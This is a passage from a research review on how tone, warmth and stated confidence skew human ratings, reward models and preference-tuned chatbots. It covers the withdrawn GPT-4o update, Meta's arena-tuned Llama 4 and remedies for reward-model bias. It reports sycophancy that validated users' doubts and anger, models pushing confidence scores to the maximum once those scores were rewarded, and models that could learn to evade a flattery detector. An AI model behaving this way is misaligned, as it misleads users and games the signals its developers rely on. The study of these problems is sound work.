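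Four reward models behaved differently from the model judges. They chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time, but often in different pairs. They disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the human judges often disagreed with each other too.

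The findings on jargon suggest how a reward model can learn to favor it more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the four reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. But in the controlled pairs, where the two answers differed mainly in jargon, people chose the version with more of it only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time.

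A likely explanation is that technical terms in ordinary answers often come with more detail or expertise, and annotators chose those answers for the detail. A reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it learns to favor the jargon as well. The people and the reward models also judged answers to different questions, which could account for part of the gap. Length showed a similar pattern. People chose the padded answer 33.7% of the time, and the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time.

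Averaged over all five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices in the controlled pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Because these correlations have opposite signs, the reward models' preference was not simply an exaggeration of people's taste. A reward model could overrate friendliness in the same way as jargon.

This is good evidence that reward models and model judges respond to an answer's manner differently from people, and it weakens the case for blaming raters alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not tune a chatbot on these rewards, so their results don't show what happens to one that is.

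### A reward for saying "Confidence: 9"

Hosking and colleagues suspected that RLHF had made Llama 2 more assertive, but they could only compare it with models from other developers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two models with their earlier versions. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tuned with PPO, and the other was Tulu 2 7B, tuned with DPO. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice commonsense questions and had it rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference tuning but clustered at the top of the scale afterwards.

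To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested the reward models on good and bad answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They made two copies of each answer and added a high confidence score, from 7 to 10, to one and a low score, from 0 to 3, to the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad.

Raters probably didn't teach the reward models this directly. As Leng and colleagues point out, preference datasets generally don't include confidence scores, so few raters would have seen a line like "Confidence: 9". The reward models may have generalized from a human preference for confident wording to a preference for high confidence scores. They may also have learned to associate high scores with quality during their original training on text, before any rater was involved. The experiment can't distinguish between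 these explanations.

Leng and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that ordinary PPO made the models' calibration worse. For the Llama model, PPO reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) in 9 of 12 tests, and in all nine it also made the model more accurate. A model that always claims to be nearly certain becomes better calibrated simply by getting more answers right.

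They also ran a more revealing comparison, which varied whether any training prompts asked for a confidence score. In ordinary PPO, none did, so the reward model rarely had a score to judge. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the same reward model judged the answers. The results below are for the Llama model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the model's average stated confidence if it was overconfident throughout.

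| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 41.1% | 46.1 points | about 87% |
| Ordinary PPO | 46.5% | 42.5 points | about 89% |
| PPO with requests for confidence scores | 44.1% | 54.8 points | about 99% |

Ordinary PPO hardly changed the model's stated confidence, which was already far too high. When the confidence score could earn a reward, the model's scores were close to the maximum throughout, although more than half of its answers were wrong. On the commonsense questions, the implied confidence was about 93% before training, 94% after ordinary PPO and nearly 100% after training that could reward the score.

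The second version also repeated the same instruction many times, which could have affected the results. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that a bias in a reward model can pass into a language model trained on it. The evidence concerns numbers rather than confident wording, and it does not cover whether bias passes from raters to the reward model.

Training can also make a model overconfident without any raters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma models on maths problems, using formulas to calculate the reward. Formulas at one end of the range left the models more overconfident. A model trained with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was well calibrated. The pattern held for other models and datasets, with one exception that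 the paper attributes to badly formatted answers. A chatbot may therefore sound too sure of itself partly because it was trained on problems with checkable answers, where wrong guesses are not penalized.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

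OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI had wanted to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, and concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In a fuller account on May 2, OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

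Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer loses 0.5 points on the primary signal and gains 1 point on thumbs-up clicks. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total reward and clicks 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ points. If the split is 60% to 40%, flattery raises it by $0.4 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ points. Changing only the weights therefore makes training favor flattery. Several small shifts in the weights could together have this effect, even if no single one would be enough. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or said what the primary signal consisted of.

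User feedback also influenced the decision to release the model. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. People who tried this version seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this "the wrong call".

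So users' reactions could have favoured an agreeable model at two points, first as a reward and then as a test. The test could matter even for a company that never trains on clicks, because building several candidates and releasing the one users like best selects for whatever manner they like.

Some former employees thought the reward itself was a mistake. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the affair, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still sees value in the signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

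This case is the strongest evidence that feedback changed a released model, because OpenAI could see its own training data and rewards, and the admission was embarrassing. But OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also suspected that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases. A firmer conclusion would require retraining the model without the thumbs signal and keeping everything else the same, which OpenAI has not reported doing.

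The case is weaker evidence about tone. A model could encourage someone's anger in a flat voice, since encouragement depends on what the model endorses. Users may have clicked thumbs-up because the model agreed with them, with the gushing style as a side effect. The feedback also came from users, so the episode provides little evidence about paid raters.

### The Llama 4 that voters liked

Three weeks earlier, Meta had deliberately tuned a model for human approval. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), its launch announcement, advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download.

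After complaints, the site's operator published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results. The operator wrote in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that the model was optimized for chat and that the company experiments with many versions.

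The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that answers in the published conversations were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The experimental version ranked second on the site, or fifth after the adjustment for length and formatting. The standard version ranked 32nd when the site added it.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*) that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of its model that could reach the top of the voter ranking. He said the released model was not tuned this way. This is direct testimony that a developer can raise a model's ranking by aiming at voters' preferences, and the published answers suggest that this tuning changed the model's style.

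It is much less clear how much tone contributed. The versions ranked second and 32nd were different models, which may have differed in answer quality as well as manner. The drop from second to fifth reflects length and formatting, not warmth. The version's fall in Arena's later regression doesn't isolate tone either. Emojis didn't help answers win votes in that regression, so the version's frequent emoticons may have been a by-product of the tuning rather than a reason for its success.

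Meta may also have gained from testing many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the count comes from data on the site's comparisons.

If 27 versions of a model are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the version with the highest score will on average appear about 20 points better than it is. If the versions also differ in style, picking the winner works like best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers. Meta could have ended up with an enthusiastic model this way even without training on any votes.

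When Singh and colleagues raised the share of the site's data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain probably came from practice with the kinds of questions people ask on the site. The experiment shows that adapting to a leaderboard's audience improves a model's results, but not that a change in tone was responsible.

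Zuckerberg also said that optimizing too much for leaderboards had led Meta "astray", because it hadn't produced the model that people used most or rated best in Meta's own products. Meta now relies mainly on its users' reports and behaviour. But Meta's own experiment with heart reactions found that users' reactions, like leaderboard votes, favour a positive tone.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

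In both of these episodes, several things changed at once. A controlled experiment published in *Nature* in April 2026 changed warmth deliberately and measured the effect on accuracy. The paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), is the journal version of the 2025 preprint mentioned earlier. The experiment started with five models: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

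The researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning or accuracy. The new versions expressed more empathy, used informal language and words like "we", and validated the user's feelings. The researchers then trained each model on the rewritten responses by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. This training used no rater comparisons and no reward model.

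Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warm models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The range of 10 to 30 points in the abstract presumably applies to particular models or kinds of message, since the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points.

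The effect depended on what else the user wrote. The researchers added sentences to the same questions in which the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the model, said how much was at stake or suggested a wrong answer:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors from the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
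| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness increased the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. This is worrying in a warm chatbot, because sad people may be the most likely to seek one out and the least likely to check what it tells them. However, messages that combine sadness with a factual question may be rare in practice, in which case the experiment would overstate the overall harm.

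Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the training content, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates were at most 3 percentage points higher than the originals', and in some cases up to 13 points lower. The cold models were more accurate than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. So fine-tuning itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors, although the warm and cold examples may have differed in ways besides warmth.

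Length didn't explain the effect either. The warm models gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and adjusting for this reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The models also hadn't become generally less capable. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

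The training examples included validating language, so the experiment didn't separate warmth from agreement. A model that learns to validate people's feelings might also validate their mistakes, which could explain much of the increase in errors when users stated a wrong belief. This is a less convincing explanation for why errors also rose on trivia questions, which give the model little to validate. The researchers checked 50 of GPT-4o's rewrites against the originals, but subtle changes in the others, such as softer corrections, could also have taught the models to be less accurate.

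Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed three of the original models to be warm. Accuracy often fell again, though by less and not as consistently. This supports the assumption, made in the earlier example of training on a preference for warmth, that a model's warm answers are wrong more often than its cold ones.

The study therefore provides good evidence that training for warmth can make a model less accurate, but no evidence that raters are why models are warm. Developers often want their models to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging" and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. A company can write these aims into its guidelines, example answers or instructions to raters, and the chatbot may sound the same in each case.

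The researchers suggest two possible reasons for the link between warmth and error. The models may have learned from human conversation that kindness and frankness often conflict, since people tell white lies to spare each other's feelings. Or raters in earlier rounds of RLHF may have rewarded warmth over correctness, and fine-tuning then brought out what the models had learned. The results fit either explanation, because developers had already trained all five models before the experiment.

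## What reduces the effect of tone on feedback data?

Developers can try to reduce the effect of tone when they collect ratings, fit the reward model or tune the language model. Several remedies have reduced bias from length, jargon or stated confidence scores, but researchers have rarely tested them on warmth. Most tests also cover only the reward model, so they don't show how a finished chatbot would sound. A remedy can also overcorrect, because raters sometimes have good reason to prefer a kind or confident answer.

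### Clearer instructions and separate scores

The easiest remedy is to tell raters what to judge. Raters asked "Which answer do you prefer?" can take tone into account, so researchers who want them to rely on their knowledge could instead ask "Given what you know, is this dose correct?" Coyne argues that the wording should fit the purpose of the rating, but says researchers still need to measure how much instructions change raters' judgements. HelpSteer2's raters seldom mentioned style, possibly because they were told to judge substance.

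Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds with feedback, short tasks and a small pilot study to find out why raters disagree. These steps should reduce misunderstandings and careless mistakes, but not a preference that all raters share. Pushing for agreement can also make the ratings less meaningful. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose strict definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Strict rules about tone could have a similar effect, as InstructGPT's instruction to reward epistemic humility may have done.

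Having someone other than the person who asked a question rate the answers may also help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because an answer that agrees with the user then also agrees with the rater. But a separate rater wouldn't know some things that only the person asking knows, such as whether the answer solved their problem.

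Raters can also score accuracy and manner separately. In HelpSteer2, they score each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (*PEBS*, 2026). Developers can use these scores to check whether raters also found a wordy answer correct. The dataset has no scale for warmth or confidence, but adding one would let raters record separately that they liked the tone, much as Sophie's teachers had a separate channel for encouragement.

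Raters' impression of one quality can still affect their scores for another. PRISM participants rated their favourite answer on seven qualities, and Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with features of the text. When the favourite was one standard deviation longer than its rivals, people rated it 0.09 standard deviations more factual and informative. The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how much information the text contained, made almost no difference (0.01). This evidence is only suggestive, because longer answers may really have been more informative.

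Having different people rate each scale doesn't fully solve the problem. When Hosking and colleagues did this, the people marking errors still missed more of them in assertive answers. Separate scores help show what raters like, but raters also need a way to check the facts.

### Help with checking facts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested such help at Google DeepMind. Crowdworkers judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Their individual judgements were right 75.1% of the time and their majority votes 80.6%. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

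Combining the two worked best. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when it was confident and sent the other 280 sentences to people, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when those people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely too much on the AI.

As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and displays that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a related problem among people correcting labels suggested by an AI, who had a weak tendency to report too few errors. Those who liked AI least were more accurate because they let fewer mistakes through.

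Checking is also slow. Jain and colleagues' participants judged about 25 sentences an hour, so comparing two ten-sentence answers would take one person around 48 minutes. The study didn't vary tone, so it doesn't show that evidence makes raters less susceptible to tone. But Sah and colleagues' participants seldom paid to check a confident adviser, so developers should probably show raters the evidence by default instead of leaving them to look for it.

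Developers can also hire experts, but experts respond to style too. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, present an open toolkit that measures which traits raters' choices favour. An AI annotator marks which of two answers shows a trait more strongly, and the toolkit compares its marks with the raters' choices:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{a - 0.5}{0.5} \times c$$

Here $c$ is the share of pairs in which the annotator finds a difference, and $a$ is how often raters choose the answer with more of the trait in those pairs. For example, if answers differed in confidence in 60% of pairs and raters chose the more confident one 58% of the time, the strength would be about 0.10. Findeis and colleagues report the same figure for confident statements in Chatbot Arena data, and −0.05 for admitting limitations or uncertainty.

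In the MultiPref dataset, the strength of the preference for wordiness was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert ratings and 0.37 in both sets from non-experts. Experts and non-experts differed less on formatting and formal language. Experts may still be much better at spotting errors such as a wrong dose, which these figures don't measure.

### Rewriting both answers in one tone

If raters can't ignore tone, a developer can remove it from the answers before raters see them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a procedure that is suitable for this, although it was designed for testing model judges. A language model first answers the question in its own style. GPT-4.1 then rewrites each of two candidate answers in that style, so that the two texts differ only in the essential part of the answer. The procedure also includes a check for any other differences.

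*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also studied model judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Restyling the answers reduced this bias, on the study's measure, from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It is unknown whether restyling would reduce human raters' preference for warmth by a similar amount.

Rewriting can also remove meaning. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) used a model to hide whether a person or an AI had written a sentence of peer review. The model was told to preserve the content of each criticism but remove, among other things, emphatic adjectives and "modal hedges" (words such as "may" and "probably"). The same instruction would change "probably not a good idea" in the flat tablet answer to "not a good idea", so raters would judge a firmer claim than the model had made.

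A safer instruction would be to remove praise and exclamation marks but keep every expression of doubt. This would remove differences in warmth but leave differences in confidence, which are partly differences in content. It would not suit condolences, because their gentle wording is much of what raters should be judging.

The developer then has to choose which texts to train on. If the developer attaches the labels to the original answers, warm answers that are also better will still win more often, and the reward model may learn to reward the warmth itself. If the developer trains the reward model only on the neutral versions, the new data won't determine how it scores warm answers.

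### Teaching the reward model to ignore tone

Another approach is to add training pairs that show the reward model what not to reward. The simplest pairs contain the same answer in two tones, labelled as a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a version that doesn't require rewriting answers in a different tone. It takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Because neither answer addresses the new question, the reward model learns not to reward a feature such as bullet points unless the content is relevant.

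Bharadwaj and colleagues used a stronger correction called counterfactual data augmentation. They took comparisons in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They kept the original winner as the preferred answer, so each new pair trained the reward model to favor an answer without the feature over one with it. They mixed these pairs with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena and fine-tuned existing reward models on the combined data.

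On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, but the results differed widely between features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The correction made sycophancy and formatting worse because the original reward models already favored sycophantic answers slightly less than people did, and lists about as much. The reward models' average score on RewardBench hardly changed, so someone checking only that benchmark would have missed the problem.

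A simplified example shows how easily a developer could overcorrect for raters' preference for warmth. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of warm and cold answers with equal content, and the warm answer wins 55 times. Adding 10 pairs in which the warm answer loses cancels the preference exactly. Adding 30 instead makes the count 55 to 75, and the tone weight becomes −0.31. At $\beta = 10$, ideal training would then reduce the share of warm answers from 20% to about 1%.

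Using thirty ties is safer but has a weaker effect. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the tone weight falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and warm answers still grow to 54% of the total instead of 65%. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs would probably have a milder effect than the losing pairs in this example, because the rejected answers in their pairs also had worse content, which could partly explain why they lost.

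These methods need someone to name the unwanted feature first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to automate this step. A model generates explanations of which features a reward model seems to favour. The researchers keep the features that look unrelated to quality, and a rewriting step adds them to rejected answers.

Some newer methods don't need such pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identified neurons whose activity closely followed five superficial features and set them to their median values during scoring. This required no retraining, and language models tuned with DPO on the resulting labels became more truthful. Few other tests have measured how a correction affects a tuned language model. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that, under their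 assumptions about how the data arise, a model can separate the factors people intend to reward from misleading ones such as sycophancy. A developer still has to decide whether warmth is misleading, which may depend on whether the model is answering a tax question or offering condolences.

### Subtracting an estimated tone weight

A developer can also leave the data alone, estimate the tone weight by regression and subtract it from the learned score, much as Arena adjusts its ranking for style:

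$$r_{\text{adjusted}}(y) = r(y) - \hat{w}\,t(y)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the estimated tone weight and $t(y)$ marks warm answers, as before. This correction takes little effort because it uses existing ratings, but it works only if the estimate reflects tone alone. In Chen and colleagues' PRISM regression, all the text features together with the model and screen position explained only 25.6% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Much of the rest could come from differences in accuracy or usefulness that the features didn't capture. If warm answers are also more useful in some unmeasured way, subtracting $\hat{w}$ will penalize them for that usefulness.

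A single weight for tone may also be wrong for some topics. The coefficient for length in PRISM was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects. If the tone weight also varies by topic, subtracting the average effect will correct too much in some conversations and too little in others.

### Rewarding confidence only when it is deserved

For confidence, the aim is to tie the preference to quality rather than remove it. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, they added a high and a low confidence score to each answer in pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They then fine-tuned the reward model to prefer the high score on the chosen answer and the low score on the rejected one.

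In the second, they left the reward model unchanged and adjusted its output during PPO:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points, and an answer 1 point below average loses 0.8. If the model states 20% confidence, the below-average answer gains 0.6 points.

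Both methods reduced the Llama model's calibration error on TruthfulQA without lowering accuracy. The error was 54.8 points with the ordinary reward, 39.9 with the recalibrated reward model, and 34.9 with the adjusted formula. On the commonsense questions, the corresponding errors were 22.2, 12.1, and 4.6 points. The methods had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, ordinary PPO scored 8.00, the recalibrated reward model 8.05, and the adjusted formula 7.87.

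Even with the better method, the model was still far too confident on TruthfulQA, where it got only 44.6% of the questions right but stated an average confidence of around 79%. The formula also rewards extremes, because the reward for any given answer is linear in $s$ and is therefore highest at either full confidence or none. The Brier score avoids this problem but requires knowing the right answers.

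Both methods treat a high reward as a sign that an answer is right. If raters preferred a warm answer with the wrong dose, the reward model would learn that this answer deserves high confidence. Leng and colleagues also tested numerical scores, so it is unclear whether their methods would change how often a model says "probably".

### Penalizing agreement during training

Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the reward only as much as necessary. They require that training not make the model agree with users' false beliefs more often than the base model did. Among all the models that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to the model that ordinary training would produce. They prove that this is equivalent to training on

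$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda\,A(y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

for prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. $A(y)$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ for the base model's answers with and without the behaviour.

The formula also works for warmth. In the earlier example with equal content and $\beta = 10$, $m_1$ was 7.4 and $m_0$ was 1, so $\lambda$ is 0.20. This penalty equals the tone weight, so the share of warm answers stays at 20%. If training would not have increased the behaviour, $\lambda$ is zero and the penalty has no effect, which protects against the kind of over-correction that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

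Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. Neither version lowers agreement below the base model's level, so neither corrects a base model that already agrees with users too often.

The method depends on a reliable detector of agreement. Developers could use a language model as a judge, a small classifier or a linear probe, which looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. But agreement can be hard to detect, because users often imply their views and an answer can endorse a view by leaving things out. A strongly optimized model may also find wording that the detector misses. For example, if a warmth detector counted phrases such as "great question", the model would learn to flatter people with different phrases.

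Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty. The nearest test is in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which used a linear probe to find signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and subtracted them from the reward. This made several open models less sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, the result came from best-of-N selection, which doesn't retrain the language model. It is therefore good evidence that a probe can provide a useful signal, but not that the signal would remain useful during long training. It also doesn't show that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of ordinary training than a cruder one would.

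### Replacing the raters

A developer might avoid human reactions by having a language model judge the answers, sometimes using written principles, as in Constitutional AI. Coyne notes that in early studies AI feedback did about as well as human feedback or better on benchmarks, and was much cheaper. A model judge doesn't get tired or feel obliged to be polite, but it can still favour some tones over others. Some model judges favoured sycophantic answers more than people did. In Findeis and colleagues' analysis of MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo also favoured wordy, heavily formatted and formal answers more than any human group did.

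People can read and change written principles, whereas a preference hidden in thousands of votes is hard to see. For example, a developer can write a principle that gives praise no credit on factual questions. Coyne also describes Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model extracts principles from human ratings. If raters had favoured enthusiasm, the method might produce a rule such as "choose the more enthusiastic answer", which a developer could delete. However, the judge still has to apply the remaining principles, and its own biases can influence how it does so.

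Rewarding a model for checkable outcomes removes the judge's taste from the reward. For example, a model's tone doesn't affect whether its program passes a set of tests. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours a wrong answer, the fault lies in the check rather than in anyone's preferences. But this method only works where a reliable check exists, and it doesn't train the model's tone. A check that doesn't penalise confident wrong guesses can also make a model overconfident. Developers can't use such checks to assess a condolence, so they will probably still need people's judgement for many everyday conversations.

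### An audit a small team could run

A team could start with a few hundred real questions, including factual ones and messages from people who are upset. A language model prepares a warm and a cold version of an answer to each, using the double rewriting from Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test checks that both versions make the same claims. The team prepares confident and hedged versions separately, and plants an error in some of the answers to see whether tone makes raters miss it.

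Suppose 80 raters each compare 10 warm and cold pairs, and the warm version wins 440 of the 800 votes, or 55%. The estimated tone weight is 0.20. Treating the votes as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.34, but one person's votes tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between votes by the same rater is 0.1, the 800 votes provide about as much information as 420 independent ones, and the interval widens to 0.01 to 0.39. The team therefore needs to record who cast each vote. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often lack this information.

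The two ends of that range would lead to very different models after training. At $\beta = 10$, if 20% of answers were warm before training, a weight of 0.01 would produce 21% warm answers and a weight of 0.39 would produce 93%. With four times as many raters, the range would still be about 42% to 83%. So a small audit can detect a large tilt toward warm answers, but it can't predict how warm the final model will be.

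The team can measure the reward model more precisely, because scoring thousands of pairs is easy. If the reward model favours warmth more than the raters did, the problem probably lies in how it learned from the data, and new instructions for raters won't be enough. The team can then generate 64 drafts per question with the language model and check whether the reward model's highest-scoring draft gets warmer as it selects from 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts. Shapira and colleagues used this check for agreement instead of warmth, and the team can run it before retraining the language model.

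Ordinary comparisons are also useful, since rewritten answers can sound unnatural. For the benchmark Arena-StyleConflict, *BiasReducer* (2026) selected pairs in which the answer people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much formatting. A team could similarly select pairs in which raters preferred the colder answer. But it should also include pairs in which they preferred the warmer one, because otherwise a reward model that always scored the colder answer higher would get a perfect score.

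After training, the team compares the new model with its starting point and, if it has the resources, with a model trained without the suspect reward. The team measures accuracy separately from warmth and hedging, and tests whether accuracy falls when users sound sad or state a false belief. *Feedback Forensics* can also compare a model's traits with those of other models, which could reveal a change that nobody thought to look for.

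Evaluators should use the same comparison to check for over-correction. If warm replies lose too often in the reward model's training data, the model trained with it can give brisk replies to bereaved people. If a detector mistakes decisiveness for overconfidence, the model can learn to write "probably" where the evidence supports "do not". People trust correct answers less when they are needlessly hedged, so this mistake could make people more likely to ignore good advice.

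To find such problems, the team can use prompts that call for a particular manner without naming it. *RMGAP* (2026) describes how a language model can write these. One might come from someone whose mother has just died, and another from someone who has a minute to decide whether to take a second tablet. The model should still be gentle with the first person and direct with the second. If it has become colder or more hesitant without becoming more accurate, the correction is too strong.
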